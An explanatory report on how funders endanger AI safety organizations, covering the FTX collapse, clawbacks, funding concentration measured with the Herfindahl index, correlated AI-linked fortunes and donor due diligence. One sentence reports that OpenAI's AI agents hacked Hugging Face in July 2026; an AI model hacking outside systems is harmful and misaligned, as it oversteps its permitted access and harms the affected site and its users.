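# How funders and investors can endanger AI safety organizations, and how to guard against it

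## Who pays for AI safety work, and what the collapse of FTX showed

Safety-focused organizations are nonprofits and companies whose stated purpose includes making advanced artificial intelligence safe. Some study how AI systems go wrong, some test new models for dangerous abilities, some lobby governments, and a few build leading models themselves. The nonprofits depend mostly on gifts from a small number of very rich people, while the companies have raised much of the money for their computers and staff from investors. If something happens to a donor or investor, either kind of organization can lose its money, or the freedom to use it as it thinks right, regardless of the quality of its work.

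The best-known case is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the main donor to a grantmaking fund, the FTX Future Fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's staff had resigned the day before (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for the fund. They thought the fund would likely fail to honor many grants it had already committed.

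According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a 2023 Reuters report, some researchers at top universities never received the funds they were expecting, while others were trying to return theirs before a court could order them to. At least 20 university researchers had grants of more than $100,000 each, and projects with university links had received over $13 million in total. A university can usually support a researcher for a while when a grant falls through, but a small nonprofit with one large donor has no parent institution to do that.

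### What FTX gave, and what became of the money

The fund opened in late February 2022. Its launch announcement (FTX Future Fund, 2022) named Bankman-Fried as the main donor to its parent body, the FTX Foundation, and listed Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as other major contributors. All three held senior posts in Bankman-Fried's companies, so the foundation's four named donors in effect drew on one fortune. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle distribute up to $1 billion.

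By June 2022 the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to ABI. That often-quoted figure leaves out the fund's last months and covers every cause it supported, including pandemic preparedness and economic growth. About $20 million of the total went to artificial intelligence, in 76 awards. In December 2022, *How FTX’s Collapse Impacts AI* cited a later New York Times count of $30 million earmarked for AI safety. The $20 million and $30 million figures could both be right if the fund kept making AI grants through the summer and autumn, as it had planned.

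According to the same newspaper count, FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organizations. Of this, $500 million was a single purchase of shares in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The other organizations together received or were promised about $30 million.

Federal prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at Alameda Research, his hedge fund. A jury convicted him in November 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud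 Conviction*.

FTX's remaining property became a bankruptcy estate, managed for the benefit of its creditors. The estate has done far better than most people expected in 2022, when the exchange was missing $8 billion in customer funds. The first payout, in February 2025, sent $1.2 billion to customers with claims under $50,000, and Fortune (2025) reported that the plan might eventually distribute as much as $16.5 billion. SolanaFloor's *FTX Recovery Trust to Distribute $2.2B in Fourth Payout* lists three further rounds of $5 billion, $1.6 billion and $2.2 billion. FTX (2026) then announced a fifth round of about $900 million for 31 July 2026, which brings the total to roughly $10.9 billion.

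That round brought total repayments to 105% of claims for customers, 103% for general unsecured creditors and 120% for holders of the smallest claims, according to Unchained's *FTX to Send Roughly $900 Million to Creditors in Fifth Distribution*. These percentages somewhat overstate the recovery because the plan values each claim at cryptocurrency prices from November 2022, when a bitcoin cost about $16,000. A customer who had held bitcoin on the exchange missed most of the later rise.

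Repaying FTX's creditors did not bring back the grants. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, published about a year after the collapse, estimated that funding was several hundred million dollars a year lower than people had expected before it. (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money, and it provided much of the early funding for AI safety.) The estimate covers all the movement's causes, not just AI safety, and it measures lost expectations more than lost payments. But organizations hire people and sign leases based on the funding they expect, so the loss was real for those that had planned around it.

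### Kinds of organization and kinds of money

How badly a funder's troubles hurt an organization depends partly on what the organization does. A research nonprofit, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mainly needs steady income over several years, since its research is slow to produce results and it has little to sell. An evaluator, such as METR, measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Readers will discount its findings if they suspect that its funders influence them. An advocacy group, which campaigns for laws or public attention, has opponents who will look up its donors. Companies with a safety mission, the largest of which are Anthropic and OpenAI, sell products as well as shares, and their investors, unlike a charity's donors, own a stake in the company.

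The form in which the money comes matters at least as much.

- **A grant** is money that a funder pays for some purpose without expecting it back. The recipient can still lose it after it has arrived, if the funder goes bankrupt and a court orders its return.
- **A pledge** is a promise to pay later, and it is lost when the donor cannot or will not pay. Many of the Future Fund's commitments ended this way.
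- **A restricted gift** is one that the donor has limited to a stated use. The organization can lose it by spending it on something else, and may have it in the bank and still be unable to pay salaries with it.
- **A loan** has to go back in any case, and if the lender fails, the right to collect it passes to the lender's creditors or to a buyer, who may be much less patient.
- **A share purchase** leaves the money with the company, and the company loses something else when the investor gets into trouble, namely its say over who owns the shares next.

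At least one FTX grantee weighed these forms against each other before the collapse. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, accepted a Future Fund grant even though one of its decision-makers already distrusted Bankman-Fried. In a comment beneath the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, this person explained that taking the grant left other funders with more money for other projects, and that it seemed to come with more freedom. But the same person had pressed Lightcone to find a different lender for a property loan, because borrowing from FTX would tie Lightcone to it more closely and for a long time. The reasoning about the loan looks sound, but the reasoning about the grant overlooked the chance that someone might ask for the money back.

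### The main funders today

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest grantmaker in AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Its spending on technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

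Several other funders also depend on a single fortune. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, which pays for academic research in many fields, including AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, so how much it can give depends on the value of a company whose models its grantees may have to criticize. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that Ruairi Donnelly and three others founded in 2019, makes grants and invests for profit.

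A new funder is not always a new source of money. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors, and most of the money it moves is theirs. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pool gifts from several donors, and Manifund runs a public platform where individuals with their own budgets choose projects. Lightcone Commons, a fund that Lightcone's head announced in 2026, started with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others.

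The safety-focused companies raise money from a different group. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. All three investors also build or sell AI products, so they have commercial interests in what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

### What a funder's troubles can do

Claims for repayment were the danger that most surprised FTX's grantees. A clawback is the legal recovery of money that a debtor paid out before going bankrupt. Recipients can face one even if they knew of no wrongdoing, and it can come years later. In July 2026, more than three and a half years after the bankruptcy filing, a Delaware judge trimmed some of the FTX estate's claims against Binance, a rival exchange, but let the estate keep trying to recover $1.76 billion that FTX had paid to it, according to Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed*.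 The sums at issue for charities were far smaller, and some grantees settled with the estate.

Companies have to reckon with forced sales, in which a bankruptcy, a court order or a regulation makes a shareholder sell. Anthropic kept the $500 million it had received from FTX, but FTX's bankruptcy estate owed its creditors cash. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) reports that the estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. An estate in that position has to put its creditors ahead of the company's preferences about who buys the shares.

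A financially sound funder can also endanger an organization through governance leverage, the power over its decisions that comes from supplying its money or threatening, even tacitly, to withhold it. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, described a milder form of the problem in the 2025 letter, warning colleagues against believing they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors." However, in the discussion beneath the Future Fund's resignation statement, a commenter from MIRI said that the institute had often publicly criticized Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder to date, and did not think this had hurt its chances of further grants. This is one insider's impression, from an organization willing to speak up, and such evidence would not include grantees who kept their criticism to themselves.

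A tainted gift, one whose donor or source of money turns out to be seriously disreputable, can damage the reputations of people who had no part in the wrongdoing. In that same discussion, readers soon argued over whether leaders of effective altruism had ignored warnings from people who left Alameda Research in 2018 after a falling-out with Bankman-Fried. Some of those who had left gave their own accounts, which differed on important points, and one denied that there had been any elaborate conspiracy. Grantees had to answer questions from staff and partners while even the former insiders could not agree on what had happened.

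These dangers come from different kinds of trouble, and a board that has just had bad news about a funder needs to know which kind it is facing.

| What the funder does | Money already paid | Money still to come | What the board has to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | The bankruptcy estate may try to reclaim it | It usually stops at once | A legal claim and a hole in the budget, possibly together |
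| Withdraws | The organization normally keeps it | It stops, often when the current grant ends | A hole in the budget, sometimes with notice |
| Makes demands | The organization keeps it, unless the agreement allows recall | It may depend on compliance | A choice between income and independence |
| Falls into disgrace | The organization may keep it or give it back, unless the law requires its return | The organization may decide to refuse it | Questions from staff, partners and the press |

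FTX went bankrupt and fell into disgrace in the same week, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a funder does only one of these. If a disgraced donor is still solvent, there is no bankruptcy estate to demand the money back, and the recipient decides whether to return it. Grantees of a company that goes bankrupt through honest bad luck may face a claim for repayment without any scandal.

Withdrawal of funding attracts the least attention of the four. In September 2023, two funds that support small projects, the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister, the Infrastructure Fund, expected monthly shortfalls of $450,000 and $550,000 over the next six months. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* attributed the shortfalls partly to a change in the funds' relationship with Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy was not in difficulty at the time and planned to increase its total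 giving that year from $650 million to $700 million.

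## Measuring dependence on one funder and one source of wealth

The simplest measure of an organization's dependence is the share of its income that comes from its largest funder. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration in markets, takes all the funders into account. To compute it, divide each funder's contribution by the total, square each of these shares and add up the squares:

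H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one funder's share, and n is the number of funders. An organization with one funder has an index of 1, and an organization with n equal funders has an index of 1/n. Squaring gives large funders far more weight than small ones. If one foundation provides 70% of a group's income and three others provide 10% each, the index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, slightly worse than the 0.5 for two equal funders. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18.

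### How concentrated AI safety funding is

The same calculation works for a whole field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists rough estimates of what 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The amounts below come from its 1 November edition.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Share | 2026 (expected), $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72% | 1,000 | 54% |
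| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 11% | 200 | 11% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6% | 64 | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 3% | 40 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 2% | 20 | 1% |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 1% | 33 | 2% |
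| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |
| **Herfindahl index** | **0.54** | | **0.33** | |

On these figures, the field went from the equivalent of fewer than two equal funders to the equivalent of three. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its giving, but other funders grew faster, and the OpenAI Foundation started from nothing. Astralis, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors and paid out over $30 million in its first 18 months. Its 2025 figure is missing, so that year looks a little more concentrated than it was.

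Several other cells are less certain than they look. Manifund took Coefficient's 2025 figure from two public grant lists, one from a fund for global catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, lists $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. With that figure, the 2025 index is 0.50.

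According to the same post, AI safety funding is on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, not counting biosecurity. But a recruitment notice from Coefficient Giving puts the two fields together at around $1 billion. If biosecurity takes $150 million of that, the index falls to 0.29. The $250 million figure for the OpenAI Foundation could also be too high. In June the foundation was finalizing a little over $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, and by November it had not published a list of them. If it gives only $130 million, the index rises to 0.36. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. None of these corrections changes the index much, because Coefficient's share accounts for most of the sum in every version.

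Counting one source of wealth as several funders is a bigger problem. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient's grants, also put $29 million into the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, the fund's first round with more than one donor. Jaan Tallinn put in $34 million. Both also promised money to Lightcone Commons. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants of its own. A group funded by all four would be judged separately by each grantmaker, but it might get most of its money from one household.

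### Funders whose money would shrink together

Many AI safety donors are correlated funders, meaning that their wealth rises and falls with the same assets, mainly stock in AI companies, so they can lose the ability to give at the same time. Even an index that traces every grant to its donor misses this risk, because it treats the donors' fortunes as independent.

The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, since its wealth is largely a 26% stake in OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the stake at about $130 billion. Five months earlier, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) had valued it at $220 billion. The estimates differ because Ransohoff assumed OpenAI was worth $850 billion, while Olson's figure implies $500 billion.

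Moskovitz and Tuna were among Anthropic's earliest investors. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shares will pay for Coefficient's grants.

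The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024, before that transfer, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* shows that a year earlier, about 41% of its assets were corporate stock, 40% were listed as other investments, and most of the rest were cash and bonds. The balance sheet does not break these totals down by company. Since October 2026, Coefficient and Good Ventures have had a policy of keeping no stake in the AI companies they invest in as part of their philanthropy. By default they donate such shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep financial interests out of their AI policy funding. The policy limits new exposure to AI shares but does not determine what happens to the old Anthropic stake.

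Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, but it is unclear how much of his current wealth is in Anthropic shares. Manifund's table has no row for Anthropic's founders and employees. Some of their money may already reach the field through advisers and pooled funds, though not through Astralis, which refuses money from major AI companies and their staff.

If all of these fortunes depend on AI valuations, the money from them can be counted as one source. Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, together with about $15 million that Moskovitz and Tallinn were expected to give through Lightcone Commons, account for roughly $1.33 billion, or 72%, of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Counting them as one source raises the 2026 index from 0.33 to 0.53. With the same grouping, the index for 2025 was 0.63, so the field did become less concentrated,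 but by about half as much as in the first calculation.

The 72% is an upper bound. Only the OpenAI Foundation's 13% is certain, and Coefficient's exposure could be anywhere from none to full. A fall in share prices also doesn't necessarily reduce grants immediately. According to ProPublica's figures, Good Ventures' assets fell by 9% between June 2021 and June 2022 while its charitable payments doubled, from $168 million to $344 million. But that fall was mild, and Good Ventures was still building up its giving, so it could absorb the fall more easily than a foundation that already pays out a large part of its assets each year.

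Good Ventures is getting closer to that position. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that the couple are approaching a "spend-down rate", the pace at which a foundation uses up its assets. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. At that pace, the assets that Good Ventures, its largest donor, held in mid-2024 would cover about four years. Other donors pay part of the total, and the couple keep adding money. They and any other contributors put $801 million into the foundation in the year to June 2024. Even so, an organization that expects to exist in ten years should not assume that its main funder will still be giving at today's rate.

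Losing grants matters less if AI companies have lost value because the technology has stalled, since the world then needs less AI safety work. But share prices also fall because interest rates rise, competitors give away similar models, or a company has a serious accident. The systems would then be as dangerous as before, and after an accident the demand for independent research would probably rise just as the money for it fell.

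Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. For Redwood, this is more a prediction than a description of its current funding, because its existing grant came mainly from money made at Facebook.

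An organization can run the same checks on its own accounts. For example, a research group might get 40% of its income from Coefficient, 30% from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and 30% from an Anthropic employee. Its index is 0.34 when counted by grantmaker. If all of the Coefficient grant and half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund grant are Moskovitz's money, the shares by fortune are 55%, 15% and 30%, and the index rises to about 0.42. If all three fortunes consist mainly of AI shares, the index counted by type of asset is close to 1, and this is the figure that matters in a market crash. The calculation takes an afternoon, mostly spent asking funders where their money comes from.

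### The Anthropic listing and the money that may follow

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised more than $80 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which is $112 billion at the listing price. Many of the company's 5,300 employees will have large sums to give too. Anthropic matches their gifts of shares with more shares, and about half of the staff take part in donation matching, according to Olson. Early employees could get a match of three dollars for every dollar they gave.

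Anthropic itself plans to put 5% of its shares, a stake worth $75 billion at the listing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. According to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the plan needs stockholder approval and lets the board add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose that form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. American law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year but sets no such minimum for limited liability companies. Anthropic also intends to keep its AI safety research inside the company, and its main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Safety nonprofits may therefore receive little of this money.

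How much new giving will follow from the AI boom as a whole is a matter of dispute. Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year is the best known, and it rests on a short calculation from May 2026:

| Source | How Ransohoff valued it | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of $850 billion | about $220 billion |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of a 13% stake in $900 billion | about $90 billion |
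| Anthropic's employees | Earlier estimate of their charitable accounts, raised for the higher valuation | about $60 billion |
| **Total** | | **about $370 billion** |

Ransohoff then assumed that the donors would want to spend 10% of these assets a year. If valuations doubled and the rate rose to 15%, annual spending would be around $100 billion. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave a figure of roughly $40 billion a year in an interview with Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), but he used the same model, so his number doesn't independently confirm Ransohoff's estimate. The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, gives a range of $50 billion to $100 billion in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026).

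The model's valuations have held up better than its spending rate. The founders' pledge is already worth more than Ransohoff assumed, although $112 billion implies that they own about 9% of the company, not 13%. But nearly 60% of the assets in the model belong to the OpenAI Foundation, which would have to give away $22 billion a year at a 10% rate. In mid-2026 its goal was to commit a little over $1 billion within a year, and by late September it had paid out less than $200 million, according to reporting that Manifund cites. Even the full goal is less than half a percent of its assets. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, is also skeptical and compares the excitement to earlier excitement over the Giving Pledge and donor-advised funds.

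The timing is also uncertain. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, when the price may be very different. Pollard names high borrowing costs and the recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia among the reasons for doubt. All these forecasts also cover every cause, including malaria and animal welfare, and nobody has a good estimate of the share that will go to AI safety. A safety organization can sensibly plan how it would use more money, but it should not take on commitments, such as a lease, that depend on receiving it.

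If the money comes, it could make the field look much safer than it is. Suppose that 100 Anthropic shareholders each start giving $10 million a year to AI safety, on top of the 2026 total. The index would drop from 0.33 to 0.14 when counted by donor, below the antitrust agencies' threshold, but rise from 0.53 to 0.67 when counted by source of wealth, with all AI-linked money as one source. The new donors would protect grantees from one funder's change of mind but leave them more exposed to a fall in AI shares. Donors could reduce this danger by selling shares soon after the restrictions end and holding the proceeds in assets not tied to AI until they give them away.

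### What research on nonprofit finances found

There is only weak evidence that a charity with many sources of income is safer. In *A Methodology for Measuring the Financial Vulnerability of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations* (1991), Tuckman and Chang proposed four warning signs that a charity would have to cut its services after a financial shock: concentrated revenue, low reserves, thin operating margins and low administrative costs. They included low administrative costs because a charity with little overhead has little else to cut before its programs.

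Hung and Hager combined 296 estimates from 40 earlier studies in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (2019) and found a small positive association between diversified revenue and financial health. Lu, Lin and Wang also pooled earlier studies in *Does a More Diversified Revenue Structure Lead to Greater Financial Capacity and Less Vulnerability in Nonprofit Organizations?* (2019) and found that diversification slightly reduces financial vulnerability, with no matching gain in financial capacity. Each additional source also adds work, since someone has to write the applications and reports and keep the funder happy.

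Some organizations do well without diversifying their funding. *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007) examined American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had passed $50 million in annual revenue, and found that most had raised the bulk of their money from a single type of source. The study covers only organizations that succeeded, so it cannot show how many others relied on one type of source and failed.

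A more basic reason for caution in applying this research to AI safety is that most of it sorts income by type (donations, fees, government grants, investment returns), because American tax forms list it that way. A charity with 10,000 small donors and a charity with one billionaire donor both count as fully concentrated if donations are their only income. The small effects in these studies are therefore weak evidence about the benefit of adding a second or third large donor. The studies are also mostly correlational, so any benefit they find may arise because healthy organizations attract new sources of income more easily.

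So a research group has no strong reason to start selling courses or consulting just to diversify its revenue. The case for seeking a second large donor depends on the specific risk of losing the first and on whether anyone could replace that funding.

### Would several large funders be safer than one?

Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, argued in July 2026 that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. He thinks the real test of over-concentration is whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew, and that many of Coefficient's grantees would fail it.

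Redwood Research would find it hard to replace Coefficient's money. Coefficient's staff have recommended more than $70 million for it over two years, or about $35 million a year. That is more than half of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its whole main round of 2026, which was spread over 115 grants. Macroscopic's grants go up to $15 million. Longview might persuade donors to give enough. The OpenAI Foundation could easily pay, but it owns a quarter of OpenAI, whose agents Redwood investigated, so its money would cast doubt on Redwood's independence. By contrast, almost any funder in the table could cover a small group that needs $300,000 a year. The largest and most established organizations are the hardest to rescue, and Coefficient is funding more organizations at that scale. Most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, including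 $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

Besides the risk of collapse, Lewars objects that a single program officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether a grantee survives. Lewars also recalls strategy meetings in which organizations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, which suggests that a dominant funder shapes decisions without asking for anything. Two further complaints are that the field takes on the funder's blind spots, and that one funder can hardly be good at both $100,000 grants for beginners and $100 million grants for institutions, which call for different speeds and different amounts of checking. Coefficient's recent changes help with speed but put more weight on individuals, because a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator.

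Lewars argues that combining fortunes in one foundation offers less security than it appears to. In 2006 Warren Buffett committed most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own, and many people praised him for it. He has since left the Gates Foundation out of his estate plans, and in July 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. If he had built a second foundation, the grantees of both would have had another funder to turn to.

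Splitting up has drawbacks, though. Every new funder needs its own investigators and lawyers, grantees have to write more applications, and funders that do not talk to each other may pay for the same project twice. Experienced grantmakers are the scarcest resource. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by Coefficient staff, predicts that a new hire would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A new foundation would probably recruit from the existing ones and delay their grants, at least for a while.

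It might not bring new opinions either. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient and Michael Belinsky from Schmidt Sciences. The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is on Schmidt Sciences' advisory board for AI safety. Lewars replies that foundations can hire from outside these circles, and points to the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. This argument is more convincing for global health, where Lewars runs a fund, than for technical AI research.

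The objection Lewars takes most seriously is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project gets funded if even one of them misjudges it. If each funder has a 5% chance of wrongly backing such a project, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n funders. That is 5% with one funder, 23% with five and 54% with fifteen. The concern is plausible in AI safety, where a harmful project might be research that speeds up dangerous capabilities.

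However, the same arithmetic also helps good projects. If five independent funders each have a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, the chance that all five reject it is only about 1%. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm a bad grant can do and how often funders err in each direction, and nobody has measured either for AI safety. Both effects are weaker when funders think alike, because they make the same mistakes.

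Lewars expects fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size even in the optimistic case, and thinks they could limit the curse by sharing their views before they act. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began something similar in 2026, when it asked nine outside organizations to support, oppose or abstain on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. The panel cannot block a grant, but a funder will have heard its objections before going ahead.

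Coefficient does not claim that one large funder is enough. Berger said in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new money arrives, according to Pollard. Lewars doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving from one year to the next. Coefficient is about to do so in 2026, but even if it doubled its giving again in 2027, it would give $4 billion that year, about a tenth of the yearly sum Ransohoff forecasts. Lewars advises donors for a living and admits to a conflict of interest in recommending that they spread their money more widely. The replacement test is valid despite that conflict, and a board can apply it now by writing down which funder would take over if its largest one left and asking that funder whether it would.

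## Checking a funder before taking the money

A board that knows how much it depends on a funder still has to check whether the funder is sound. Donor due diligence means establishing who is offering money, where it came from and whether accepting it could harm the organization. Charity regulators are mainly concerned with crime and reputation, but a safety organization that hires people based on a three-year pledge also needs to know whether the donor will be able to make the third payment.

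### The checks, in order

A check should start with the legal entity that will pay. A donor may give personally or through a company, a foundation or an account at another charity, so the name in the announcement can differ from the name on the bank transfer. The name on the transfer matters if the donor goes bankrupt, because a claim for repayment normally comes from the estate of whoever paid. In England and Wales, a board can look up charities and companies on public registers, as the charity regulator recommends in *Due diligence monitoring and end use of funds* (Charity Commission, 2011).

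*The Woolf Inquiry* (Woolf, 2011), an investigation of the London School of Economics' links with Libya, considered when a recipient should look past a foundation to the source of its money. It treated this as a matter of common sense, usually unnecessary for an old and well-known foundation such as the Wellcome Trust but possibly necessary for a newer one. By that standard, most large AI safety funders need a closer look, since their donors are alive and their fortunes recent. The board should ask how the donor made the money, what assets the fortune now consists of, and how much of the pledge the foundation already holds in cash.

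The next things to check are the funder's accounts, lawsuits, regulators' actions and sanctions lists. An audit covers only what the auditors examined, so it helps to ask whether they looked at internal controls, the procedures that stop insiders from misusing money. If a web search turns up an allegation, the Charity Commission suggests asking how old it is, whether anyone proved it, and whether the page only repeats what others alleged. For a very large gift, someone should also call a few people who used to work for the donor.

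A small organization can't do all this for every gift, so it needs thresholds. The scale below is an example for a group with a budget of $2 million a year, and no regulator prescribes these cut-offs.

| Size of gift | Checks | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Under $20,000 | Name and sanctions list | Staff, under a written policy |
| $20,000 to $200,000 | Also the legal entity, a web search and the donor's own account of the money's source | Executive director |
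| $200,000 to $500,000 | Also accounts, scope of the audit, lawsuits, and confirmation of the source from someone other than the donor | Board |
| Over $500,000 | Also the donor's main assets and calls to former colleagues, repeated every year | Board |

Some kinds of funding call for a closer look whatever the amount. *Due diligence and fundraising*, a guide from the UK's Fundraising Regulator, includes anonymous gifts, gifts through an intermediary, loans, cryptoassets and money from abroad among them. The last would apply to nearly every large grant to a British AI safety group, because most of the funders are American.

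The person who asked for the gift should not approve it or be the only one who presents it to the board. That person has put in months of work and may have a relationship with the donor to protect.

The last step is to write down what the organization checked, what it could not find out, who disagreed and why it accepted the money. A page or two is enough. The record lets a later board see whether the reasons still hold, and may help show good faith if a bankruptcy estate asks for the money back.

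### What the checks would have found at FTX

People in the effective altruism movement had serious doubts about Sam Bankman-Fried years before the FTX Future Fund opened. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, four executives of his trading firm, Alameda Research, confronted him in April 2018. They had prepared a document accusing him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. He refused, and the rest of the management team left along with about half of the 30 employees.

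Around that time and over the following months, Alameda's co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to leaders of the movement. According to TIME, these included Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism; Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Sources said that leaders played down the complaints as startup squabbles or a case of "he said-she said." But by the end of 2018, senior figures were debating whether Bankman-Fried should stay on the Centre's board, and he left it in 2019. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an ongoing investigation.

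None of the people who gave these warnings predicted the fraud, and prosecutors date its start to 2019, after the split. But some of what they described resembled the eventual failure. A former Alameda engineer, Naia Bouscal, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and pooled its own money with its trading capital. The US securities regulator later alleged that there was no meaningful distinction between FTX customers' funds and Alameda's.

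The complaints about bookkeeping were probably better evidence than those about character. *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, written by someone who worked at Alameda for about three months in early 2018, describes Bankman-Fried as a bad chief executive but reports a mixed experience of his honesty. Bankman-Fried did not mind when the employee told job candidates not to join, and Alameda paid the employee in cash for a stake that nobody had yet put in writing. There was less room for argument about the accounting, and the former employee agreed that Alameda's books were bad and that a better prediction had been possible there.

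Effective Ventures, the parent organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to conduct the investigation that MacAskill and Beckstead were waiting for. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. The investigation did not settle how leaders handled the warnings, and Effective Ventures published no further details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. It has since made its donor checks more rigorous, but other boards cannot learn from its report where the old checks fell short.

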